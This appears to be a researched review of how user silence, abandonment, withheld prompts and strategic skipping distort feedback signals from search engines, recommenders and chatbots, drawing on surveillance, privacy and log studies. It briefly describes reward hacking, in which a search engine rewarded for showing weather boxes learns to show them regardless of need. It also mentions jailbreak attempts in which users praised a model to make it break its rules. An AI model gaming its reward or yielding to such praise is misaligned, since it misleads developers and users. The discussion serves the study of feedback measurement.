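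*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a trial of a warning panel that appears in a simulated ChatGPT after someone sends sensitive information. All participants used the version without the panel first, so if they disclosed less in the second session, either practice or the panel could be the reason.

### Under observation

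The best randomised evidence on surveillance comes from ordinary internet use. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 people in German-speaking Switzerland 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic, and had a 70 percent chance of being a version that drew attention to data collection. For example, one ordinary article covered a new abortion ban in some American states. The surveillance version described women who deleted period-tracking apps because they feared that someone could use their data in connection with the ban.

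After each article, the researchers asked participants whether they felt comfortable searching for information on the topic and, if so, to paste in a result. For some topics they also asked a personal question that participants could decline to answer, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID.

Reading about surveillance reduced the odds that someone would search by 13 percent and the odds that they would answer the personal question by 23 percent. If half of people would otherwise have searched and half would have answered, these effects would lower the shares to about 47 percent searching and 44 percent answering. Comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 on a five-point scale.

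Each person received both kinds of article at random, so stable differences between cautious and open people cannot explain the results, but the content of the articles might. The surveillance versions raised people's general sense that someone was watching them online by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, a much smaller change than the drop in comfort with sharing opinions. Reading about women deleting their apps may have made that topic feel risky without changing how closely watched people felt overall. The researchers also dropped two of the 19 topics because the surveillance versions had not raised people's sense of being watched at all.

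The effect may also fade quickly. Participants who happened to receive more surveillance articles were less willing to search on average, but were not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. Festic and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment on 500 mostly female students in Austria, in which teaching people about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour. Much of the earlier evidence on search engines comes from non-randomised comparisons of traffic before and after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by America's National Security Agency, when searches for sensitive terms fell.

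People also behave differently when they expect a particular person to check on them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions and could then switch to an AI's recommendation. The researchers told some of them that a member of the team would review how they used the AI. The other participants followed recommendations that differed from their own answers 79 percent of the time. Those who expected a review did so 6.9 percentage points less often and got fewer answers right, even though pay depended only on performance.

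These people ignored useful advice, apparently because they worried about how relying on it would look. If a model were trained on which advice people accept, their refusals would count as evidence that the advice was poor. The experiment shows that an audience can make people avoid help they would otherwise use. But participants chose answers instead of typing questions, so it doesn't show whether an office worker whose manager can read his chats would ask fewer questions.

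### Refusing money to teach a machine

The experiments that come closest to testing whether people avoid something in order to train a system use money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so a player who refuses a small share gives up money.

Treiman, Ho and Kool found in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that people gave up money to teach a system to be fair. They report five further studies in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) and conclude that people change their behaviour to instil the routines they want in an AI. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

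The game doesn't have the main weakness of the music-player experiment. A researcher can't assume that a listener likes the song she skips, but can assume that a player would rather have a dollar than nothing. If she refuses the dollar more readily because an AI is learning from her, she is avoiding something she wants in order to influence what the AI does later. A system that inferred her preferences from the refusal alone would conclude that she preferred nothing to a dollar.

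Many people refuse unfair splits even when no machine is learning, so only the extra refusals when one is learning are evidence of teaching. The sums were also small, and the game makes fairness hard to ignore. Players who teach an AI to be fair may be acting for other people, whereas a listener who protects her feed wants better songs for herself. The game therefore shows that people will give up a little money to train a system, but not how often they make sacrifices to improve their own recommendations.

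## What search and chat logs show about silence and leaving

Experimenters can control what people believe about a system, but they usually watch a few hundred people for a short time. Logs cover ordinary use by millions of people but don't record their reasons. Search companies had long treated a search without a click as a failure, so they were the first to study what it means when someone reads a page and leaves.

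### Searches that end without a click

In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda used data from Google, where they worked, to question the habit of treating a search without a click as a failure. They called such a search a good abandonment if the results page met the user's need. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" sees the exchange rate on the results page and has no reason to click.

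The researchers randomly sampled abandoned searches from one week of Google's logs in autumn 2008. A search counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. The sample contained 400 phone searches and 400 computer searches each from the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each type from China. Google's privacy rules excluded searches containing personally identifying information, so the sample may miss some of the more private searches.

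The researchers couldn't ask these users whether they had found what they wanted, so they read each query and judged whether a results page could, in principle, have answered it. The table gives the share of queries they thought a page could answer.

| Country | Abandoned searches on phones | Abandoned searches on computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
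| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

Li and colleagues present these figures as upper bounds. They judged each query against an ideal results page, so a search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia counted even though Google's page didn't give the fare. They also counted ambiguous queries if a page could answer at least one likely interpretation.

They then checked the pages Google had returned, which clearly or possibly met the need in 70 percent of the answerable phone searches and 56 percent of the answerable computer searches. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) cites the study's stricter American estimates that 36 percent of abandoned phone searches and 14.3 percent of abandoned computer searches were probably good.

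Even the upper bounds can miss some satisfied users. One of the researchers was watching a basketball game and searched on his phone for "iupui", the initials of a university that was playing. The researchers would have classified this as a search for the university's website, which a results page can't replace. But he only wanted the university's name, so he read it on the results page and put his phone away.

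Good abandonment also depends heavily on what people are looking for. In the United States, 43 percent of the answerable searches on phones were for local addresses or phone numbers. In China, weather accounted for 18 percent of the answerable searches on phones but less than 1 percent of those on computers.

Searches for local businesses were the largest group of answerable searches on Chinese computers but made up less than 3 percent on Chinese phones. Li and colleagues found that Google often answered such searches poorly in China. They suggest that phone users, for whom searching took more effort, may have stopped trying after earlier failures. If so, abandoned searches of this kind were rare because people had stopped making them, and a company that took low abandonment as a sign of success would have been wrong.

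### What people do on the page

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction in how people read and touch the screen. They gave 60 people, mostly computer scientists, five short tasks on a phone, such as finding a sports score or converting a measurement. After each task, participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as satisfied.

One of their measures estimates how long someone spent reading an answer box on the results page:

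reading time = sum of (seconds each view was on screen × share of the screen the answer filled)

If the answer fills half the screen for six seconds and then a quarter of it for four, the estimated time spent on it is 3 + 1 = 4 seconds. Participants who spent more time on an answer, relative to its size, tended to be more satisfied, and those who swiped more tended to be less satisfied, but both correlations were weak. Total time on the page did not correlate significantly with satisfaction, probably because people linger both when they are reading an answer and when they can't find one.

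A model that combined these gesture measures with facts about the query and the session classified 75 percent of abandoned searches correctly. That is a modest improvement over a model without the gesture measures, which reached 73 percent, and over calling every abandoned search bad, which would have been right 68 percent of the time. The gesture measures helped more in a second test, on searches from real logs that paid judges had labelled, where they raised accuracy from 64 to 68 percent. Calling everything bad would have been right 55 percent of the time in that test.

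Participants were satisfied with 194 of the 274 tasks, or 71 percent, so the 68 percent does not show that most people left unhappy. The figures differ because Williams and colleagues counted any search without a click as abandoned, even if the person then searched again. When someone succeeded on the third attempt, the first two searches counted as bad and only the last as good. An analyst who judged each search separately would therefore conclude that most silence means failure, while one who judged how each task ended would conclude the opposite. The 71 percent can't be applied to everyday searching either, because the researchers chose tasks that a results page could answer.

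The researchers also tested an optimistic rule, which assumes that a user who neither clicks nor rephrases is satisfied. It classed about 300 searches as satisfying, but only 45 percent of them were. Those searches outnumbered the tasks, so some of the rule's mistakes were early attempts that people followed with a different search.

Williams and colleagues could have reached 78 percent accuracy by including features that the search engine controls, such as whether the page displayed a weather box. They left these out because a search engine rewarded for weather boxes might learn to display them whether or not anyone wanted the forecast. This would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. People's gestures are harder for a search engine to influence, though a page that made people read slowly might still score well.

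### Feedback from people who stay

Chat has almost no clicks, so researchers have looked for reactions in the user's next message. Liu and colleagues labelled each user message after the first in 109 conversations as praise, negative feedback or neither.

Their conversations came from two public collections. People whose conversations are in WildChat had free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and mostly used them for everyday tasks. Those in LMSYS-Chat came to a site for comparing models, and many were testing what the models would do. The proportion of messages containing feedback rose as conversations went on:

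| User's message | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Nearly all of this feedback was negative, but that doesn't mean the assistants nearly always failed. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, although a user might ask for this as the next step in a job that is going well. The LMSYS-Chat figures are probably too high, because the researchers reused conversations in which an earlier team had already found feedback, whereas they chose the WildChat conversations at random.

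The method excludes people who left after one answer. It also misses how users reacted to the last answer in every conversation, because no message follows it. Suppose a user rejects three drafts of a letter, likes the fourth and closes the window. The log then contains three complaints and no praise. Praise may therefore be scarce partly because satisfied people have no reason to write again.

The praise that does exist can be misleading, because it can be evidence of a safety failure as well as of good work. In LMSYS-Chat, the requests that preceded praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. When Liu and colleagues read them, they found many attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to break its own rules, in which users praised the model to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, however, the requests that preceded praise were the best on average, perhaps because users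 were thanking the model for handling a difficult task well.

This comparison used 1,000 messages of each kind from each collection and relied on a language model to find the feedback. When the researchers checked this model against their own labels, it had found only 36 percent of the messages with feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. The examples they read show that people sometimes praise a model for misbehaving, but the study doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often.

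Refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses and were about as common before complaints as before praise. Refusals might bother people less than poor answers do. People might also tend to leave silently after a refusal, and so appear in neither group.

A user's last message can help explain why they left. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), an analysis of students' ChatGPT logs, found that thanks often came at the end of a successful exchange. Frustrated messages, such as "thats still wrong", were among the strongest signs that a student would not continue. Leaving therefore probably means the user has given up if it follows a frustrated message, but not if it follows thanks. Neither clue is available when a user leaves straight after an answer.

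### What dissatisfied users do next

Researchers have to ask people about dissatisfaction they don't put into words. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 107 people share 307 of their conversations, mark the answers that had dissatisfied them and explain what was wrong. The most common complaint about the 511 marked answers was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what the person wanted, and the most serious was that its information was wrong.

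The researchers examined what these people typed next. Some repeated the prompt, spelled out what they wanted, pointed out the error or changed the task. Often they did nothing, and even when they tried something, 72 percent of the dissatisfaction remained unresolved. When someone did nothing, the log shows only a new topic or the end of the conversation after that point.

People who knew little about language models were more likely to do nothing or just repeat the prompt. Written complaints therefore come disproportionately from people who understand the technology, so a developer who learns from those complaints will have less evidence of what beginners need. Customers who use companies' service chatbots react in similar ways. *When chatbots fail* (Zhang, Liang and Wu, 2024) identifies four ways they cope with a failure, including accepting it and withdrawing.

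A much larger and more recent study had more encouraging results. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on the Claude website from April and May 2026. They found some form of friction in 49.7 percent of them, and users actively tried to recover in 78.7 percent of those. So users met friction without trying to recover in only about a tenth of all conversations. They visibly rejected the output in 1 to 2 percent.

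Assistants improved greatly between the two studies, which may explain part of the difference, but the studies also measured different things. To protect users' privacy, a language model labelled the Claude conversations using only their text. If someone read a poor answer and left without replying, the text contained no sign of friction to label. Kim and colleagues' participants could mark such an answer themselves. The 78.7 percent is therefore a rate among people whose trouble was visible in the text, and the rate among everyone who had trouble is probably lower.

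People also leave an assistant for other tools without being unhappy with it. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), participants could use both a chatbot and a web search engine. They did not tend to move from the chatbot to web search out of dissatisfaction, since the chatbot had always given them an answer. A company that had only the chat log couldn't tell whether someone left to check a source or to find a better answer.

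### Detecting dissatisfaction in a message

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used Kim and colleagues' data to test how well various models could identify messages from dissatisfied users. They took 824 messages from the English conversations and labelled a message dissatisfied if the user had marked the answer just before it as dissatisfying, which was true of 17.8 percent.

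Each model ranked the messages by how likely the user was to be dissatisfied. If a developer flagged messages from the top of the list down, the score would be roughly the share of flagged messages whose users really were dissatisfied, averaged over the whole list. A random order would score about 17.8 percent and a perfect one 100. The best model scored about 33 percent, which is better than chance but would still produce many false alarms.

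The user's reply was barely more informative than the answer it followed. One small model scored 33.1 percent with only the reply and 32.0 percent with only the answer. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9 percent with only the reply, but 19.9 percent when it also had the answer.

One reason for this drop may be that users change the subject when they have finished with it, not only when they are dissatisfied. In one example, ChatGPT explained how to build a search function, and the user's next message was a line of code for displaying the results. GPT models given both messages wrongly classified the user as dissatisfied, possibly because the new message did not follow on from the answer.

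The opposite error occurs when unhappy people sound content. One user asked for ten more unusual uses for a brick and marked the list as dissatisfying, though their next request, for five more, looks like enthusiasm. In a smaller set of Japanese conversations, someone corrected the assistant about which television programme they meant but had not marked its answer as dissatisfying, so even an explicit correction can be a normal part of getting something done.

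The test was small, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have made the task easier. More data might produce better models, but some replies may contain no trace of how the user felt, and no model could detect dissatisfaction from those. The test also included only people who wrote another message, so it didn't measure accuracy for users who left without replying, who provide even less to analyse.

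Many other studies treat outside readers' judgements as the truth. For *WildFeedback* (2024), four experts labelled 50 conversations for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and settled disagreements by discussion. A model that matches such labels has learned what a message conveys to a careful reader, but Saito and colleagues' results suggest this can differ from what the user felt.

*WildFeedback* also lists sharing more personal details as a sign of satisfaction, so differences in how private people are can distort the result. The man who wanted financial advice but kept his income to himself wouldn't show this sign however good the advice was, and someone who confides in every chatbot would show it even after a mediocre answer.

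### When software treats leaving as failure

Some developers are more confident about what leaving means. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that searches an AI agent's past conversations for unhappy users and identifies what went wrong. The system recommends changes to the agent's instructions, tools or reference documents rather than retraining the model, and a person reviews each recommendation.

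The system treats "ends session abruptly" as a high-confidence signal, in the same category as a thumbs-down or a software error. Any signal in this category sends the conversation for diagnosis. A second category contains signs that depend on interpreting what the user wrote: rephrasing, repetition, negative language and a sudden change of topic.

Zhao and colleagues' own documents disagree about how much an abrupt exit should count. A conversation's score is the highest value of

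signal weight × confidence that the signal is present

and a score of 0.7 or more leads to diagnosis. In the list of signals, abandonment has a weight of 1. In the instructions for the software that detects the signals, abandonment means that the user gives up with words such as "Never mind" or "Forget it", and its weight is only 0.5. Even if the software is certain that the user gave up, the score is 0.5, which is too low to trigger a diagnosis. Under the first version every abrupt exit counts as a failure, while under the second not even an explicit "Forget it" is enough on its own.

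The search evidence doesn't support the first version. If a third or more of abandoned phone searches were probably successful, leaving can't be as reliable a sign of failure as a thumbs-down. Good abandonment could be even more common in chat, because an assistant fully answers many questions for which a search engine would only offer links. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave silently, and the Bayes' rule calculation needs both rates.

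The best defence of TRACE's rule is that TRACE is for agents that do office work, such as checking invoices, rather than look up exchange rates. Someone who leaves halfway through approving a payment is more likely to have met a problem than someone who has just read a weather forecast. Li and colleagues' data fit this view, since the searches that people could happily abandon were those with short answers. But this only justifies treating an exit as evidence of a problem when the job is unfinished, because a user who leaves abruptly after the last step may simply be done.

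The published tests don't settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues tested TRACE on 75 invented conversations, 60 with a dissatisfied user and 15 without. TRACE classified all of them correctly, but so did a language model that was just asked whether the user was dissatisfied. To find the cause of dissatisfaction, TRACE starts with the user's correction of the agent and compares what the user expected with what the agent did. Someone who leaves silently provides no correction, so TRACE would have little evidence of the cause even if it was right to flag the departure.

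One of the invented conversations also shows a failure that no measure of satisfaction would detect in time. A clerk asks whether a $45,000 invoice is ready to pay. The agent applies an outdated rule that requires extra review only above $50,000, although the limit is now $25,000, and tells the clerk to follow the standard process. The clerk does so and returns to complain only after an audit finds the mistake. Until then, the log would contain a clear answer and a user who left after getting it. Under Li and colleagues' definition, this might even count as a good abandonment, because the clerk was satisfied when the conversation ended.

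### Searches that people stopped making

The studies so far concern people who at least began a search or a conversation. To find questions that people withheld, researchers have compared what large groups looked up before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents about the National Security Agency that Edward Snowden had leaked. Such a comparison is called a natural experiment because an outside event, rather than a researcher, changes people's beliefs.

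Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. His method, an interrupted time series, fits a line to the months before the event and tests whether the line breaks afterwards:

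views = *a* + *b* × (month) + *c* × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + *d* × (months since June 2013)

Here *c* is the sudden change and *d* is the change in the trend. Penney found both an abrupt drop in views, of nearly 30 percent in one analysis, and a shift from a rising trend to a falling one.

The main objection is that something else may have changed at about the same time. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, interest in terrorism would have been fading by June even without Snowden's leaks. Penney also tracked articles on other subjects, which did not show the same break, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation. But this comparison doesn't rule out a decline in interest specific to terrorism.

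Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied a wider range of topics in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They collected Google's figures on the popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries and had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government or embarrass them. They compared how searches for sensitive and less sensitive terms changed after June 2013. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. In the United States, the drop was mainly in these terms, but in other countries searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

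News about one subject is less likely to explain this comparison, because the terms covered many subjects, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Google's public figures give each term's popularity relative to all searches, so a term's figure can fall because people searched more for other things. Some people may also have moved to a search engine that promised not to track them and asked the same questions there, which is different from not asking at all. The randomised Swiss experiment by Festic and colleagues avoids some of these problems, and its effect on searching was smaller than Penney's figure might suggest.

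An assistant's developer could make a similar comparison after a data breach or a change in privacy policy, by checking whether sensitive topics lose more traffic than others. This would give an estimate for a group, but would not identify who had held back or what they had wanted to ask. It would also miss the effect of long-standing shame, just as the June 2013 comparison could not detect questions that people were already too embarrassed to type.

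## Surveys and interviews about hidden interests and withheld prompts

Researchers can ask people what they held back and why, such as a video they liked but skipped or a question they decided not to type. But people may not remember, and those with the most to hide are probably the least willing to tell a researcher.

### What people do to their feeds

In the winter of 2022–23, Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 100 people whose answers they analysed, nearly 60 described doing something to shape their feed. The figure is rough because the survey asked which actions people took, presuming they took some, and because the respondents were older than typical TikTok users.

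Cen and colleagues asked participants in their music-player experiment a similar question: whether they try to "talk" to the algorithms on their own platforms or "hide" things from them. Participants answered in their own words. About 47 percent of the answers described strategic behaviour, 28 percent did not, and the rest were unclear. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions. The 47 percent figure had a standard deviation of 19 points, so ChatGPT could easily put the share near 30 percent in one session and near 65 in another, even though the answers were the same. Averaging the sessions reduces this variation, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that ChatGPT made every time.

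Both percentages include people whose avoidance does reflect dislike. One TikTok user scrolls quickly past videos they don't like so that the algorithm won't count them as interests. The skip is strategic, but a pipeline that labelled it "not interested" would be right.

Another of Haupt and colleagues' questions gives a better estimate of how many people hide something they like. They asked what respondents would do differently if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record what they watched. Fifty-nine said they would change nothing, including 14 who thought their recommendations would get worse, and nine said they would explore new topics. Ten would watch things they don't want anyone to associate with them, such as embarrassing videos, and another nine would watch videos they now avoid to keep similar ones from clogging their feed. So about a fifth of the respondents described an interest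 they keep from TikTok, roughly a third of the number who shape their feed. This figure is also rough, because people can't be sure how they would use a feature they have never had.

### Why people hide an interest from a feed

Cen and colleagues read the answers to their own survey by hand to find out why people behave strategically. Some respondents didn't want the algorithm to typecast them. One listener sometimes likes a song but doesn't press the thumbs-up, because they may enjoy only one type of song by that artist. Another person tries to remain unpredictable on YouTube by "liking" videos they dislike, "disliking" videos they enjoy, subscribing to dozens of channels and leaving the room while videos play. They find what they want through their subscriptions. A recommender could learn very little about this person from their likes or dislikes.

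Other people were trying to help the system. Several approved songs they found mediocre, or even disliked, to get more from the same artist or genre. One of Haupt and colleagues' respondents described using avoidance this way as well. This person watches videos from the "right" categories to the end, even dull ones, skips videos from the "wrong" categories, and deliberately closes the app on a wrong one as a signal to the algorithm.

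Such messages may be about something other than the video's topic. Haupt and colleagues asked people which of several videos they would engage with if they wanted to see less make-up. Most chose American football over dog training or a romantic comedy, and weightlifting over dance or hip-hop. More than half explained their choices with traditional ideas of what men and women watch. Someone who plays a weightlifting video might therefore have no interest in weightlifting.

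People also avoid things to keep a passing interest or another person's taste from affecting their account. One of Cen and colleagues' participants worries when a friend with different taste wants to search for music on their phone. Another keeps several YouTube accounts so that links from friends don't affect the main one. Such a person may ignore a link before knowing whether they would enjoy the video, in which case the missing click isn't evidence of their opinion of it.

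Embarrassment is another motive. One participant searches for anything embarrassing only in incognito mode, a browser setting that keeps no history on the device, because they expect related ads afterwards. Unlike the typecast listener, who fears boring recommendations, this person may fear that someone will see their screen.

Some interests are missing from a feed even though the user isn't trying to hide them. Haupt and colleagues asked people which parts of their identities TikTok represented badly. A hiker followed no hiking accounts, someone with a keen interest in religion preferred to pursue it somewhere "less frivolous", and a shop worker didn't want to see retail videos after work. TikTok would be right not to show them these videos, but it would be a mistake to infer that the religious respondent doesn't care about religion. Another respondent always skipped one annoying creator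 and suspected that TikTok had treated this as a lack of interest in the whole topic.

### Prompts that people withhold or disguise

Hiding information from an assistant may deprive a user of an answer she needs, which is a greater loss than the video she misses by hiding an interest from a feed. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users, 15 of whom had edited what they typed to protect sensitive information. Ten had left out or falsified details, four had asked only for general advice, and three had cleaned up text before pasting it in. Five had avoided some tasks altogether.

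The proportion was similar in a study of a more sensitive subject. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who were assigned female at birth and had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Fifteen had deliberately withheld information. The researchers sought equal numbers from states that ban abortion and states that allow it, because the Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

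The table gives examples from both studies.

| What the person wanted to protect | What the person did | What the assistant received |
|---|---|---|
| Her identity | Asked for career advice but named a different college in the same university system | A question about the wrong college |
| An unpublished paper | Asked for proofreading of one or a few sentences at a time | Fragments without their context |
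| A company's data | Described how the data was organised, because company policy forbade sharing it | A more general request for analysis code |
| Details of her menstrual cycle | Asked a general question | A question that could have come from anyone |
| Information about a miscarriage | Wanted to ask Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, but didn't | Nothing |

### What they are afraid of

Many people worry about what companies will do with their words, but training is only one of their concerns. Twelve of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees mentioned possible misuse by institutions, such as selling data or failing to delete it. Three feared that someone would steal or reuse their ideas. One of them, a woman who wrote fiction, thought ChatGPT might pass her work on to others. Only three raised the risk that a model might memorise its training data and reveal it to other users. One had seen this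 happen when he typed a classmate's name and a coding assistant added the classmate's school ID number. After the researchers explained the risk to the other 16, most remained unconcerned. Similarly, 12 of Kaleva and colleagues' 18 participants worried about companies selling their data, while four worried about its use in training.

Employers and teachers deter people through rules and through the fear of being found out. Five of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees were careful with work material because of company policies or confidentiality agreements. Three others feared that people would find out they used ChatGPT at all. One hoped her professors would never learn that AI wrote her emails to them, but she used it anyway, so her fear kept no prompts out of the log.

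Fear of the law has a stronger effect, at least on one topic. Fifteen of Kaleva and colleagues' participants felt comfortable or neutral asking chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, but 12 felt differently about abortion. In states that ban abortion, six participants said they would not ask a chatbot about it, mainly because of the legal risk, while two had asked or would. In states that allow it, four would not ask and five had asked or would. The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

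Some participants in states where abortion is legal had other reasons not to ask. They preferred more reliable sources or believed that a chatbot would only tell them to see a doctor. People who expect a refusal may never ask, and then the log contains neither the question nor the refusal. A developer might conclude from the small number of refusals that the assistant rarely turns people away.

Shame can keep people from asking a chatbot about something, but it can also lead them to ask a chatbot instead of a person. Eight of Kaleva and colleagues' participants mentioned stigma or distress, for instance over sexually transmitted infections. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for health and relationship advice, some respondents valued chatbots as a refuge from human judgement. One man who otherwise liked using them would not discuss his gender or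 sexual orientation with them. People who have not come out may benefit most from such a refuge, but a leak could also harm them most. Another respondent was uncomfortable asking for advice about intimacy because it would involve a partner who had not consented.

Users sometimes leave out details for reasons other than secrecy. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees pasted only parts of her résumé into ChatGPT because selecting the whole document was too much trouble.

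### Memory and temporary chats

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's January 2026 help page on ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT might save details without being asked, and advised people not to enter anything they wouldn't want it to remember. It added that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked.

Many users don't know enough about memory to avoid topics because of it. Of the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted software development, 15 knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one conversation to another. Only 12 knew about features such as Memory or Temporary Chat, a mode that keeps a conversation out of ChatGPT's memory. Some participants said they might now be more selective about what they shared, and one planned to use temporary chats or turn memory off for some tasks. They were telling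 a researcher what they intended to do, and may not have done it.

Some users avoid certain subjects with assistants that have memory. Interviewees in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) would share some kinds of information but not others. One feared that someone could combine harmless details, such as a school and a student ID, into a profile that identified a person.

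People also object when an assistant brings up a painful subject. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) had vented to a chatbot and did not want similar topics to come up next time. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI companions and assistants, including the Chinese products Doubao and DeepSeek. One interviewee had bad experiences with the AI's memory every three or four days and wanted it to ask before using what it remembered. The researchers treat attempts to close, redirect or restart a conversation as evidence of how far users want memory to reach. A user might therefore leave a conversation because the companion mentioned her divorce, even if its advice was good.

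These users had raised the subject themselves and later wanted the AI to leave it alone. There is much less evidence that users never mention a subject in order to keep it out of future conversations.

The evidence is clearer that people fear being misread. Six of Kaleva and colleagues' participants were uncomfortable with the risk of wrong inferences about their reproductive health or choices. One imagined asking about abortion out of curiosity, then becoming pregnant later and having a miscarriage. Someone who saw her history might insist she had had an abortion. Her reasoning resembles that of the listener who skips a song to avoid a week of similar ones, but she has far more to lose. Most participants, 13 of the 18, were comfortable with chatbots making inferences about them.

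Sharing an account can also distort the evidence about a user's preferences. Another participant shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. Like the YouTube user who protects a feed, one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees hesitated to share her ChatGPT account because she believed other people's questions would make its answers worse for her.

Temporary chats make the missing data harder to interpret. If a developer excludes them from training, it can't tell from the training data whether someone asked about debt in a temporary chat and got an answer, or never asked at all.

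### People who hold little back

There is also plenty of evidence that people tell chatbots a great deal. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, examined 5,000 English-language conversations from the WildChat collection. Software detected personal information in more than 70 percent of them, and GPT-4 identified other sensitive subjects in almost 15 percent. One user felt lonely while their parents were divorcing, another asked about the age requirement for taking steroids, and someone included a passport number. Personal information also appeared in unexpected places, including 48 percent of translation requests.

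The 70 percent overstates how much people reveal about themselves. The software counted the names of people and organisations, so a character in a story could be counted, and it sometimes mistook pieces of code for web addresses. The sensitive subjects included hobbies and schoolwork, while healthcare appeared in only 4.1 percent of conversations. WildChat's users had also agreed to share their data in return for free access, and people who worry about privacy might have refused. But Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that the arrangement may have encouraged people to make more sensitive or forbidden requests. The examples still show that some people confide in chatbots even after agreeing to let others see the conversation.

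People who strongly need help may have even less reason to hold back. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United Kingdom who had mental health conditions and used chatbots for support. The interview guide included privacy concerns, but participants did not discuss privacy in detail. One man felt free to tell ChatGPT information he had withheld from his therapist, because he knew it wouldn't judge him. Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with Copilot than with a doctor or counsellor. For these men, the chatbot's log may be more complete than a professional's notes.

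A few participants filtered what they typed. One removed identifying details from documents, and another avoided telling her "whole intimate life story". The sample favours frank users because the researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots for mental health support. They suggest including people who needed support but decided against using a chatbot in future research.

In other cases people disclose things because they aren't thinking about privacy. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed ten computer science students at a university in the north-eastern United States. The students used a simulated ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract, without knowing that the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight showed no sign of considering privacy and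 shared most of the sensitive information in their materials. One withheld a few details at first, and one barely used the chatbot.

In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal information, such as names or social security numbers. Of the nine students who tried to send some or most of the sensitive material in their tasks, eight used the panel to remove or disguise at least part of it. Four also began deleting details by hand before sending. The documents described invented people, so the students weren't risking their own secrets, although the researchers encouraged them to treat the information as real. The change suggests that the students had shared more earlier partly through inattention, rather than because they had decided it was safe.

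Only two students turned off the chatbot's memory, and several kept it on because it made their work easier. This may underestimate how willing people are to turn off memory in the real ChatGPT, because turning it off in the simulation made the chatbot forget everything except the latest message, even within the same conversation.

### How people can be both worried and frank

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* reports a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. 82 percent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, 47 percent had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and 35 percent had discussed their finances. At least 29 percent must have considered such conversations sensitive and discussed their health anyway, because 82 and 47 percent add up to 129 percent.

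This is not necessarily a contradiction. People show a doctor medical records they consider sensitive, because their objection is to what might happen to the information afterwards. The respondents' other answers fit this explanation. When they judged hypothetical cases in which someone shared their chats, they cared whether they had consented and whether the chats were anonymous. On average, they also refused to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month.

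People also weigh the risk against their need. Eight of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees accepted the risk to get the benefit, a trade one of them called "a fair game". Nine felt that companies and governments already had their data, so telling ChatGPT would make little difference. For some of Purohit and Heuer's participants, the alternative was months on a waiting list, and a person in that position may share everything despite worrying a good deal about privacy.

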